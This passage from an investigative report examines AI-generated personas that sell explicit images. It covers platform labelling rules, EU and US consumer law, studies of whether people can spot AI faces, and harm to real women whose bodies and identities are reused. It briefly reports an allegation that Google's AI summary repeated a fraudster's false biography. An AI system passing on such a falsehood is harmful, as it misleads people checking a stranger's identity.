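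OnlyFans tries to connect the identity document to the pictures. It allows AI-generated or AI-edited content only if it "clearly features the verified Creator", according to a May 2026 summary of its help page by AI Creator Ops, a site that tracks platform rules for AI creators. To enforce this, OnlyFans has to compare a creator's uploads with the person who passed the identity check, perhaps months earlier. Jessica Foster's page passed the check before OnlyFans removed it.

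### Five sets of rules

The rules differ widely between the sites where operators attract followers and the sites where they collect payment. The entries for Instagram and TikTok describe their labelling rules as of June 2025. TikTok's guidelines still required labelling in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

| Site | Wholly invented personas | Labels | Identity check for people who post |
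|---|---|---|---|
| OnlyFans | No | A caption such as #ai | ID and two photos |
| Fanvue | Yes, with a label | In the bio, in the caption or on the picture | ID and a matching selfie |
| Instagram | Yes, without nudity | Compulsory for realistic video and audio, but not for still pictures | Not normally |
| TikTok | Yes, without nudity | Compulsory for realistic pictures, video and audio; a hashtag is enough | Not normally |
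| Reddit | Depends largely on the forum | Depends largely on the forum | A few forums ask for proof |

Instagram didn't require operators to label still pictures made with AI, and many synthetic personas post little else. Meta said it might label such pictures itself if it detected signs of AI. For content only edited with AI, Meta moves the label into the post's menu, where few viewers will look. A face-swapped video of a real woman could well count as edited content.

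On Reddit, much depends on the volunteers who run each forum, as their different responses to Claudia showed.

Fanvue's written rules are fairly strict. *Is AI content allowed on Fanvue?* requires "clear and prominent" disclosure and bans content intended to deceive. Three or more moderators are supposed to judge whether AI content complies. Since December 2025, Fanvue has also barred undisclosed AI pictures from the parts of a profile that people can see before subscribing, according to *API Access & Usage Policy Updates* (2026). The penalty for a first offence is mild. Fanvue removes the profile from the site's Discover section until the operator fixes it, and existing subscribers keep paying.

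The label is less prominent than the rules suggest. Fanvue puts it at the very bottom of the creator's bio and tells customers to scroll down and check for it before they subscribe. Customers who miss it can't get a refund on the ground that the woman is AI-generated, because Fanvue considers them already informed. The operators that Indicator studied had apparently tried to make the disclosure even less visible.

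### Labels in practice

For *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Gao, Ahmed and colleagues collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms, including the porn sites Pornhub and XHamster, between April and June 2025. Just over two thirds of the platforms had explicit rules on AI-generated content, and the rest relied on their general rules. Most of the policies dealt with labels or with content that would break the rules even if it weren't AI-generated. Fewer covered making money from AI content, which is the purpose of a synthetic persona that sells nude images. The study doesn't measure whether the platforms enforce their policies.

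The nonprofit AI Forensics tested enforcement in June 2025 for *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*. Its researchers opened new accounts and searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, such as #trump, #history and #health, as users in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently judged whether each of the top 30 results contained AI imagery. They saw only the pictures or video, so that labels and hashtags couldn't influence their judgment. After some practice they disagreed on about 4% of the posts, and they settled these by discussion.

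About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. The researchers report that 58% of these videos had no label or other disclosure on June 16, and 41% had none on June 26. The 41% figure is hard to reconcile with their results by country for that day, when 38% had no disclosure in Spain, 55% in Germany and 77% in Poland. Well over half were probably unlabelled on both dates. On Instagram, only three of 13 AI posts had a label, but 13 posts are too few to give a reliable rate.

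The people who posted the videos added all but one of the official labels on TikTok. TikTok has told regulators that it labelled more than 4 million AI-generated videos within a year, which could be true on a platform of that size. But its automatic system added almost none of the labels in this sample, as expected if provenance data are rarely still attached when a video is uploaded.

The labels that existed were often hard to see. TikTok accepts a hashtag as disclosure, and some creators put it at the end of a long description that viewers had to expand. An Instagram video of invented interviews with people in Iran had a description that began "EXCLUSIVE: Interviewing Iranians", and the hashtag #ai appeared only after a click. People who used Instagram in a web browser saw no official AI labels.

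A video can also lose its label when someone copies it. The researchers found an AI-generated clip of an explosion that its maker had clearly labelled on YouTube. Somebody reposted it on TikTok without the label and presented it as real footage from Iran.

The audit didn't look for personas that sell nudes. Their operators probably label their content even less often, because they may lose customers by admitting that a persona is synthetic, a risk that someone making AI videos of Donald Trump as a toddler doesn't face. The reviewers could also count only the AI videos they recognised, so the figures may omit the most convincing ones, which most need a label.

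### The duty to label in the European Union

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a late amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged.

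The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons", objects, places or events, so it isn't obvious that the term covers a woman who doesn't exist. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include generated people who could plausibly exist, and explicitly mention realistic AI-generated "personas". The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret "existing" more narrowly.

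On the Commission's reading, anyone running a persona like Emily Hart today would almost certainly have to label her pictures. The Act exempts purely personal use, but regular earnings make the use professional. It also applies to operators outside the EU if they can expect people in the EU to see the pictures. The Commission's example is posting deepfakes on the open internet. Sam would not be exempt just because he is in India and his customers are American. His original pictures are from early 2026 and don't need labels, because the duty doesn't cover deepfakes from before August 2.

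The test is whether a picture would falsely appear authentic to the people likely to see it, whatever its maker intended. The students who made Claudia would therefore not be helped by their defence that they "never really said" she was real. They might have had a better argument that $100 from a joke was not a regular income.

An operator could also argue that the persona is a work of fiction. The Act allows a less intrusive disclosure for creative and fictional works, but only if their nature is evident to the audience. A man scrolling through Instagram, unlike a film audience, has no warning that he is watching fiction. The Commission also rules out the less intrusive disclosure for a synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product, and a persona whose main purpose is to sell nudes seems at least as commercial.

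People must be able to see the label without special software by the time they first see the picture. An invisible watermark doesn't count, and neither does information that people can easily overlook, such as a notice under layers of menus. By that standard, a tag at the bottom of a Fanvue bio looks doubtful, and it doesn't inform people who see the persona on Instagram first.

Fanvue says the law requires it to label AI creators clearly, but does not name the law. Article 50 makes the operator responsible for labelling the pictures. The Commission says sites that only host other people's content are not responsible for labelling it, though it encourages them to preserve labels. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms such as Instagram and TikTok to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent marks on deepfakes as one way to do so.

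#### Chats and generators

Article 50 also requires companies that provide AI systems for talking to people to design them so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule may affect the trade more than the labels on pictures. It seems to cover software that answers subscribers in a persona's name, including Fanvue's own. The rule does not apply if a human properly reviews and sends the replies, but the Commission warns that the mere possibility of review is not enough. It also applies when the software imitates a real performer.

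Companies that provide image generators must also mark the output in a form that software can read and offer a way to detect the mark. An image must be marked if a face has been replaced, but not if it has only been cropped or had minor colour correction. Generators already on the market before August had until December 2, 2026 to comply.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to combine several kinds of mark, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). If most companies comply, checking a picture for marks should become much more useful. The Act also covers open-source generators, but it can't add watermarking to the copies of older models already on people's computers.

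Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Fines must be proportionate, so an operator who makes a few thousand dollars a month would face far less. The authorities would also have to find that operator, who may be using an invented name in another country. Anybody can file a complaint, and the identity documents that paid pages hold could be the easiest way to trace the operator.

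Labelling laws elsewhere are patchier. Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country that requires labels nationwide on every kind of AI-generated content in public online spaces. A label doesn't make an image lawful if it shows a real person without their consent. Fanvue has a separate takedown procedure for such images under American and British law.

### The cost to real performers

Real performers already bear much of the burden of existing checks, in some respects more than the operators of AI personas do, and stricter checks to close these gaps could add to this burden. Fanvue forbids human creators to wear masks or other coverings that prevent it from identifying them, but it lets AI creators cover their personas' faces. As a result, a real performer on Fanvue can't hide her face from her family or employer.

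The checks also produce sensitive records. Fanvue may ask the owner of a restricted account for headshots and body shots that show identifying marks such as tattoos, according to its help page. A leak of these files could connect a performer's legal name to her stage name and her body. A similar leak would embarrass an operator like Sam, but a performer might face a stalker who now knows where she lives, or lose a job she holds elsewhere.

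Some people can't pass identity checks, for instance because they have no valid passport or no longer look like the photo in it. They may move to private messages, where nobody checks age or consent. Age and consent checks are the best argument for the present system, since they help keep out minors and people being forced to perform. They are worth having even though they do little to expose synthetic personas.

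Asking for more documents would do little to stop the personas, because most operators are real adults who can supply them. Sites would do better to compare the pictures on a page with the selfie they already have. They could then confirm to customers that the woman pictured is the verified account holder without revealing her name.

YouTube has a related, voluntary system. Creators who provide an ID and a short video of their face can have it search newly uploaded videos for their likeness, so the people who hand over their data benefit from doing so. But the system looks for faces and would not help a woman like Bunni.

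Matching faces on a paid page has drawbacks too. The site would have to keep scanning performers' faces for as long as they worked there, and the software might reject a real woman because of a wig or heavy makeup. It also couldn't confirm a performer who doesn't show her face. If the check were voluntary, she could skip it, but customers might then assume she was AI-generated. A reasonable compromise would be to let performers choose to have a trained reviewer compare other features in private, and to delete the comparison pictures afterwards. That would cost more than an automated scan, and performers would still have to trust the site to delete the pictures.

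## What paying customers lose

The company that hosts a paid page may know who collects the money, but customers usually have to judge for themselves whether the woman exists. If they guess wrong, their loss depends on whether they were paying for pictures or for contact with a person.

### A picture or a person

Claudia's makers thought they were selling pictures. By that argument, their buyers lost nothing, because they wanted porn, got it and never asked whether she was real.

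Research on the pictures gives the argument some support. In *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, Zakreski, Marečková and colleagues (2026) asked 649 Czech adults who are attracted to women, nearly all of them men, to rate 30 nude figures, including photographs, AI-generated images, sex dolls and cartoons. Participants found the photographs more realistic but the AI images more attractive. However, the study included only five AI-generated figures, and the researchers had picked the best of several attempts at each.

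Viewers' beliefs about whether a picture is real may also affect how arousing they find it. In *Real is the new sexy*, Marini, Ansani and colleagues (2024) showed 57 people 60 real photographs of models in underwear and told them that some were AI-generated. The participants reported more arousal at pictures they thought were real, but this belief explained only about 3% of the variation in their ratings.

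In a second study, the researchers told 108 people which pictures were supposedly real and which were AI-generated. The paper's text reports more arousal at the "real" pictures, but its table shows higher averages for the "AI" ones. The table's rows may have been swapped. Either way, the difference was less than a quarter of a point on a six-point scale.

The operators' defence is fairly good if a customer pays only for pictures, but most paid pages sell more than that. Ashley, the sex-worker organiser, told Dickson that sites like OnlyFans depend on the idea that a subscriber interacts directly with the model. Ashley expected customers to pay extra for real people, as they do for handmade knitwear.

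Sam advertised Emily Hart in the same way. In one clip that KQED played, she has just come home to her tiny New York apartment after a 12-hour shift at Bellevue Hospital, and "all I can think about is how much I missed you". The job, the apartment and the feelings are all invented. Sam said that a persona needs a personality because people who feel connected to her will buy her services. If the life story helps to sell the page, the operator can't easily claim that customers pay only for the pictures.

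Operators could make a stronger case than the students did by arguing that many real performers don't write their own messages either. Subscribers suing Fenix, which owns OnlyFans, allege that agencies hire "chatters" to impersonate performers. They also allege that chatters handle most or all of some performers' conversations with fans, according to *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* (2026). Emily's customers may have had a better chance than those subscribers of reaching the person who took their money, since Sam answered some of them himself.

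This is a fair criticism of those performers, but it does little to excuse the operators. A customer who writes to a real woman and gets a reply from a chatter has still bought pictures of someone who exists, posed for them and could read his message if she wanted to. Emily did not exist, so she had not posed for the pictures her customers bought and could not read their messages.

### Customers who know

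Some customers know a persona is synthetic and don't mind. Sam told KQED that two or three people wrote that they thought Emily was AI-generated but would support her anyway because she supported Trump. He also said the subscribers he told didn't seem to care. Dickson concluded that most of these men don't care whether the woman is fake.

The evidence for that is thin because it comes from Sam, who has an obvious interest in believing that he hurt nobody, and because customers who felt cheated may have left without writing to him. Others asked whether Emily was real or AI and then talked about their day. They had at least some interest in the answer, even if they would rather not have heard it. Dickson thought many of them were willing to suspend disbelief to feel close to someone.

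There is a market for openly artificial porn, as the licensed twin of Lily Phillips shows. In the Czech survey from late 2023, about 40% of the people who had watched pornography had seen some that was AI-generated. This makes it harder to excuse operators who don't disclose that their personas are artificial, because if customers don't care, operators lose nothing by telling them.

### Whether customers can tell

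The r/faces moderator's answer to all this was that buyers should beware. That advice is reasonable only if an ordinary buyer has a decent chance of spotting an AI-generated woman, and many experiments have tested whether people can.

The best-known early study, by Nightingale and Farid in 2022, found that people struggled to tell AI-generated faces from real ones and judged the AI faces more trustworthy. The generators of that time are now out of date, but some later results are no more encouraging.

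Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people one face at a time. Half were photographs, and half were portraits the researchers made with StyleGAN3, an older kind of generator. Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, spotted 41% of the AI faces. Two groups of ordinary people spotted 31% and 30%, and they were more likely to call a real face fake than to call an AI face fake. Other ordinary participants saw a real face and an AI face side by side and picked the fake correctly 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

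People did much better in a larger experiment with newer generators. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 judged 20 portraits each. The AI portraits were made with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. On average, people were right 85.2% of the time. The most useful clues were the image's texture and a painting-like look, which developers are presumably trying to fix.

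Accuracy also fell steeply with age. Between the ages of 25 and 65, it dropped by about 24 percentage points on phones (0.6 points per year) and about 9 points on computers. Emily's first correspondents seemed to be in their sixties and seventies, and people mostly use Instagram on their phones. Among phone users, older men did better than older women, which slightly helps a mostly male clientele.

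Even this advantage disappears with harder pictures. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on 120 difficult cases, a mix of real photographs and carefully chosen Midjourney images, and they were right 54% of the time. The results seem to depend heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. Operators also choose their pictures and can discard any that look odd, so Pavão's difficult cases may be closer to what a customer sees.

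Customers may also be more likely to believe a persona is real if they find it attractive. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 150 people saw 109 photographs of real faces and were told, falsely, that about half were AI-generated. They judged 44% of the faces to be fake. Men were more likely to accept a face as real if they found it attractive, although the effect was small.

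#### Training

A customer could try to learn to spot AI-generated faces. Gray and colleagues gave new groups about five minutes of training on typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* and *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* describe other short courses. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) instead drew people's attention to the overall impression a face makes.

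| Study | People | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 146, compared with 124 untrained people | 5 minutes on visible flaws | Super-recognisers caught 64% of AI faces instead of 41%, and ordinary people 51% instead of 31% |
| *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* | 184, some of them untrained | One short session | Accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but people got worse at recognising real faces |
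| *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* | 32 US intelligence analysts | 30 minutes | Accuracy rose by 9 points, mostly because they recognised more real images |
| Dawel and colleagues | 45 | Overall impressions of faces | Everyone improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled |

Even after training, Gray's ordinary participants were only guessing, because they called real faces fake about as often as AI ones. The last result in the table is much more promising. The trainers pointed to six qualities, including symmetry, expressiveness and attractiveness, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*. A generator learns patterns that many faces share, so the faces it makes tend to be a little too balanced and typical, as Scientific American explains. In a replication at the University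 of Victoria in Canada, people improved in less than an hour, according to the university's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*.

But the researchers tested the method only on StyleGAN faces, and it may work less well on a paid page. Real performers also tend to be attractive, and many retouch their photographs, so a customer who distrusts symmetrical, pretty faces would suspect many real women.

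#### From the experiment to the paid page

The participants in these experiments knew that some of the pictures were AI-generated, and detecting them was their only task. A man scrolling through Instagram has no such warning. None of the experiments used nudes or video of a real woman's body with an invented face, which is probably harder to recognise. But a customer can look at dozens of pictures of the same persona and take as long as he likes.

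Even a fairly skilled customer would wrongly suspect many real women. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which appears to reuse Kim and Kim's data, reports that people correctly identified 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real ones. If 1 profile in 20 is synthetic and a customer judges each from one portrait with that accuracy, about three quarters of the profiles he judges synthetic would belong to real women.

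He could also ask an AI model or other people for help. According to that study, the best AI models now do better than young adults at this task. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, suggests that a group may be able to detect fakes that individuals miss. Claudia's career ended in roughly this way. But many customers would be embarrassed to post a nude they had paid for and ask strangers about it.

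Given the results of these experiments, "buyer beware" is a poor defence for operators. A customer who believes the persona is a real person has usually made an ordinary mistake, while the operator knows it is AI-generated and can say so in a sentence.

### What comments reveal about belief

Comment sections are the most visible sign that people believe these personas are real. Tangermann (2026), in *Boomers on Facebook Are Leaving Comments*, collected examples from under AI-generated videos. "Kylie Blaze", a supposed mechanic, complained that older men would scroll past her and got almost 1,000 comments, many from men promising they wouldn't. "Issy Dexan", a supposed gymnast, called herself dumb, and one man assured her she wasn't and offered to hold her. Tangermann concluded that the commenters had no idea the women weren't real.

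Many of the commenters probably didn't realize the personas were AI-generated. That would fit the experiments, in which accuracy at spotting AI images falls with age, and the Czech survey, in which older participants found AI-generated nudes more realistic than younger participants did. But Tangermann didn't interview any of the commenters. Some may have been playing along, as people do with a character in an advertisement, and some of the accounts could be automated or belong to the operators. One man who wrote to "Kylie" seemed to follow dozens of such personas, either because he is unusually easy to fool or because he likes AI-generated women.

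Comments are also a biased sample, because people who recognise a fake often scroll past without saying so. Even a sincere comment doesn't mean that the man who wrote it would pay. Private messages from subscribers are better evidence, but few operators have shared them with reporters.

### Four kinds of loss

#### Money

The documented payments are small, such as the $10 or $20 tips that Emily's customers sent. No public figures show how much a typical customer spends on a synthetic persona over a year, or what share of the trade's income comes from people who think the woman is real.

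A deceived customer still receives pictures, so his loss is the difference between what he paid and what he would have paid had he known the woman was artificial. If he spends $30 on a page and would have paid $10 for the same pictures from an openly artificial woman, he loses $20. If he would have paid nothing, he loses the full $30. Two Illinois men who sued OnlyFans over chatters in 2025 argued similarly that they would have paid less or not subscribed at all if they had known who was writing to them, according to 404 Media's *OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking*.

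#### Attachment

Some of Emily's customers told her things they may have told nobody else. They wrote that they were lonely, that they hated their wives or hadn't shared a bed with them for years, or that a parent had recently died. Dickson told KQED that Sam felt guilty about this and found it easier to deceive an imagined crowd of gullible men than individuals with real problems.

Sam's account is good evidence that customers confided in a woman who didn't exist, because he had little reason to invent something that makes him look bad. It doesn't show how they felt afterwards, and no reporter seems to have asked any of them. A lonely man might feel humiliated when he learns the truth, or he might think the conversations had helped him anyway. Instagram and Facebook accounts can also disappear overnight, as Emily's did, so some customers may have lost contact with her without learning why.

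#### Personal data

The customers who sent Sam intimate videos of themselves presumably meant them for a young nurse in New York, but the videos went to a student in India whose name they didn't know.

The subscribers who sued Fenix over chatters similarly complain that strangers pretending to be performers saw their private messages (Edwards, 2024). With a synthetic persona, this happens to every deceived customer who writes, because the woman he thinks he is writing to doesn't exist.

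#### Blackmail and romance fraud

An operator with a customer's name, his complaints about his wife and a video of him naked has enough to blackmail him. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Sam threatened anyone, and there is no well-known case of blackmail by the operator of a persona that sells nudes. The risk is real, but for now it is inferred from what operators hold and how other criminals have used such material.

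Most evidence of romance fraud comes from schemes that don't involve AI-generated personas. In IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Claims She's the 'Most Catfished Woman on the Internet'* (2026), the OnlyFans creator CeCe Rose says that her team found 371 fake accounts in one day and that impersonators use her identity to manipulate fans and ask them for money. This is similar to the trade in synthetic personas, except that the fake accounts use a real woman's identity.

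*The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI* (Prada, 2026) describes an American man who allegedly posed as a professional football player, dated at least 26 women and took $1.3 million from them through fake investments. That is an average of $50,000 each, a thousand times Emily's largest reported tip. Unlike customers of synthetic personas, the women met a real man, and he asked for their savings. When they searched for him, Google's AI summary allegedly repeated the false biography he had spread online. A customer who looks up a persona's life story could be misled in the same way.

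### Consumer law

Whether a persona's customers have a legal complaint depends mainly on what the operator claimed and whether the claim mattered to them. The main rules predate image generators and apply to any seller, even if no separate law requires an AI label.

#### The American test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do.

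The false statement, such as "F/19" or an invented nurse's account of her shift, is usually easy to find. An omission also counts if what the seller does say leaves a false impression. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

Caveat emptor might apply if customers act unreasonably, but the FTC's test of reasonableness is less strict than the moderator's. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. An operator who targets older men therefore can't rely on what a computer science student would notice. The detection experiments suggest that a reasonable person could easily be fooled.

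Telling customers later that a persona is artificial may not keep the seller within the law either. American courts have long held that a seller who wins a customer's attention by deception breaks the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. Sam's Instagram posts had already brought paying subscribers to the page by the time he told them Emily was artificial.

The operators' best remaining argument is that the deception isn't material, meaning that it isn't likely to affect customers' decisions. The woman's existence probably does affect them, at least for customers who pay to exchange messages with her, though a false hair colour probably wouldn't. The FTC normally presumes that a seller's express claims are material, since sellers make them in order to sell, and Sam said that was the purpose of Emily's personality. A few customers told him they didn't care, but that doesn't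 settle the question, because the test is the likely effect on customers generally. An operator whose page sells only pictures, with no messages and hardly any life story, would have a reasonable case.

The FTC has applied these rules to invented women before. In 2014 it accused JDI Dating, a British company, of using fake profiles to send flirtatious messages to people with free accounts, who had to pay to reply. The company agreed to pay $616,165. In 2016 the owners of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, paid $1.6 million to settle a case that included allegations about fake profiles of women. Both cases were settled without a ruling, and both companies had many more customers than Sam did.

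#### Britain and the European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids misleading statements and omissions that are likely to lead the average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Britain has had nearly the same test since April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that a "transactional decision" includes the decision to enter a shop, as well as the decision to buy. By the same logic, it should include the decision to follow a link from Instagram to a paid page, so a persona's false life story could break EU rules on unfair commercial practices before the customer spends anything.

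The directive also protects groups who are particularly vulnerable because of their age or "credulity", if the seller could reasonably foresee the effect on them. This is nearly the opposite of "buyer beware". An operator who says that a persona works because her audience is gullible has come close to admitting that the effect was foreseeable.

These laws apply only to traders, so an occasional seller might escape them, as with the EU's labelling duty. EU countries must offer misled consumers remedies such as compensation, a lower price or the right to end the contract. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without going to court.

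#### Fraud

Criminal fraud is harder to prove because it requires intent, and American courts have disagreed about whether a customer who gets what he paid for can be a victim. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out the fraud convictions in a case about Miami nightclubs that paid women to pose as tourists and bring men in to buy drinks. The court said the jury should have been told that hiding the women's jobs was not by itself enough for fraud, because a man who was tricked into coming but paid the listed price for a drink still got what he paid for.

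Claudia's makers offered a very similar defence. But in 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* that a person can commit fraud by obtaining money through a material lie, even without intending to cause the victim a net financial loss. The argument that the customer got the picture he paid for is therefore weaker than it was. The court didn't settle exactly how important the lie has to be, so an operator could still argue that whether the woman existed was a minor issue.

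#### Suits and refunds

There is no well-known case of a buyer suing the operator of a synthetic persona that sells nudes, a prosecutor charging such an operator with defrauding buyers, or a regulator ordering refunds. A private refund or a small claim could easily have gone unnoticed. The women in the Arizona lawsuit are suing over the use of their own pictures, not on behalf of customers.

The closest litigation concerns human chatters who write for real performers. In a suit filed against Fenix in July 2024, subscribers cited the company's promises of "authentic relationships" and the chance to "direct message with this user". In April 2025 a federal judge let the Californian subscribers' claims proceed, but not those of three plaintiffs from elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025). The Californian claims went ahead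 despite site terms that send disputes to English or Welsh courts.

*OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim* reports that the Californians later lost too. They lost because of the contract, because their allegations weren't specific enough, and because of Section 230, an American law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Section 230 wouldn't protect an operator like Sam, who made the false statements himself. A site whose own software writes messages in a persona's name may have less protection than OnlyFans had, though courts haven't settled that. A customer would still have to find out whom to sue and show which statements he relied on.

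Subscribers may sometimes have more success under more ordinary rules, such as those on automatic renewal, where a claim doesn't depend on who is in the pictures. McGrady (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Revives Auto Subscription Lawsuit Against OnlyFans*, reports that an appeals court has revived a suit by two anonymous subscribers under California's automatic renewal law.

Most deceived customers probably won't try any of this. A lawyer costs far more than a few $20 tips, and Fanvue's rules don't allow refunds on this ground. A complaint could also expose the customer. The judge in the Fenix case let the plaintiffs stay anonymous because their private messages discussed their sexual interests, according to Law360's *Class Suit Against OnlyFans Over ‘Chatter’ Scheme May Proceed Anonymously* (2025). A man who had complained to Emily about his wife would have even more reason not to complain publicly.

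## What happens to real people whose bodies and faces are used

Unlike the men who pay for synthetic personas, the real women whose videos or faces operators use never chose to be involved, and many of them find out from a stranger. Their legal options depend heavily on whether the operator kept or replaced the face.

### Stolen bodies

In spring 2024, "Sophie Skye" had 258,000 followers on Instagram, and her operator sold subscriptions for $20 a month on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly. 404 Media reports that many of the Instagram videos came from BlackWidOF, an OnlyFans model who had 607,000 Instagram followers. The Patreon page was full of pictures of Angela White, one of the most famous performers in pornography, with Sophie's face in place of hers.

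The two women lost different things. Models like BlackWidOF post free clips to bring customers to their own pages, but the altered versions of her clips brought customers to a competitor. One got more than 15,000 likes. In White's case, the subscribers paid for the pictures themselves.

Meta deleted the accounts the reporter asked about, and Fanvue suspended one persona's page while it investigated. Patreon didn't reply. A woman who reports her own stolen video may not get as much attention as a journalist does.

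Some people who teach the method know that it is wrong. One YouTuber, whose tutorial had 1.7 million views, based a persona on the athlete and model Mikayla Demaiter and put its face on her TikTok videos. In a comment, he told viewers not to copy him and to ask "your girlfriend/sister/mother" instead, or to hire somebody on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. In a later tutorial, he bought a clip from a Fiverr model but also used stolen videos again. It is unclear whether he told the model that her body would appear with another face. If he didn't, she agreed only to make an advertisement.

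Operators also alter stolen videos to suit particular fetishes. The linked Instagram accounts that 404 Media traced, for example, changed women's faces so that they seemed to have Down syndrome. Other accounts showed AI-generated women with amputated limbs. The women who made the original videos never agreed to appear in fetish material about a disability. Although probably nobody with Down syndrome appears in the videos, the accounts may also harm people who have it by encouraging strangers to fetishize them. Nobody seems to have measured this.

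Hill (2026) reports in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* that TikTok and Instagram took steps to remove AI-generated influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent.

### Stolen identities

An impersonator needs the woman's face, and usually her name too. Kylie Brewer, the target of the fake OnlyFans page in January 2026, makes videos about feminist history. She objected to people's assumption that fake pictures are "not as damaging", according to Complex's *Influencer Says AI Deepfakes Were Used to Make Fake OnlyFans Account*. She is right, because the harm to her reputation depends on what people believe about the page.

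Brewer was one of many targets. 404 Media cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated about three million sexualised images around New Year, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

Brewer's impersonators were harassers, but many others want money. CeCe Rose, who has more than 2.2 million Instagram followers, has hired security teams to find and remove impostors, and her team found 371 fake accounts in one day. IBTimes UK reports that one fan allegedly lost $80,000 to them. These figures come from Rose's side, and some of the accounts may have reposted her real pictures without using AI. She appears to be the Cece Rose whose videos appeared with the face of "Adrianna Avellino" in place of her own, in which case operators have used both her identity and her body.

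Malwarebytes' *Scammers target OnlyFans users with deepfakes* (2026) describes how such a fraud typically works, based on reporting by USA Today. Scammers open accounts on sites such as TikTok using material taken from a real creator. They use deepfakes to promise her fans a live chat, then collect the money in advance and stop answering. The fans lose their money, and the creator may get the blame.

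Impersonation can also put women in physical danger. *OnlyFans Stars Warn AI Deepfakes Are Luring Fans to Their Homes* (Puri, 2026) reports warnings from Elaina St. James and other creators, one of whom said she could be "hurt or killed". A man who arrives at a woman's home after weeks of messages from an impostor may believe that she invited him, though she has never heard of him and has had no chance to warn him. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens.

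#### Athletes

In December 2026, IBTimes UK's *Olympic Stars Eileen Gu and Mikaela Shiffrin Targeted by Deepfake Porn* reported on fake athlete accounts that link to paid OnlyFans pages. Some apparently posed as volleyball players at the University of British Columbia. The fake pictures of Gu and Shiffrin are separate from these accounts. *Abusing Athletes*, López G.'s study for the research company Graphika, describes how 4chan users made sexual images of five female athletes during the 2026 Winter Olympics and shared them with one another.

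Less famous athletes are targets too. Alexus Fillmore, who plays college basketball in Colorado, found that someone had made explicit AI pictures of her. A Facebook page that looks like hers but isn't has about 27,000 followers, according to Fox 7 Austin's *College athlete from San Marcos was targeted by AI-generated explicit content*.

Impersonating a real college athlete helps an impostor because the athlete's life story is true. Reporters discredited Jessica Foster's supposed army career by checking with the Army, but a suspicious customer who looks up a real player will find her on the team's website, with a matching photograph.

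### Faces in the training data

Farid warned that a generator could also reproduce a real woman by accident. The scholar Sophie Maddocks told Penn Today that many of the sexual images in the training data are there without the consent of the people in them, and that it is difficult to separate these from the rest.

The evidence that generators accidentally copy pictures from their training data is fairly weak. In the best-known test, from 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues chose the 350,000 pictures duplicated most often in Stable Diffusion's training data. They generated 500 images from each picture's original caption and looked for near copies. They found about 100, including photographs of named people, or roughly 1 for every 3,500 pictures, even though these were the pictures the model was most likely to have memorised. An operator who asks for a young woman with black hair and bangs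 isn't using a training picture's original caption, so accidental copies should be much rarer.

The test used an early model and counted only near copies, so it would have missed a recognizable face in a new pose. But such a resemblance is hard to interpret, because among millions of young women, some will look like any given persona by chance. There is no well-known case of a persona whose face turned out to be an accidental copy.

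Deliberate copying is much better documented. The Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable tools on a single platform for making images of identifiable people, mostly women. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022.

Deleting such tools doesn't get rid of them. In a study of sexual fakes on 4chan, Cui and colleagues found links to 1,451 sexual AI models, 864 of which reproduced a particular person. Nearly all the links led to one archive. The sites that first hosted the archived models had deleted 63% of them at least once, but people could still download them.

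### Whom people choose to depict

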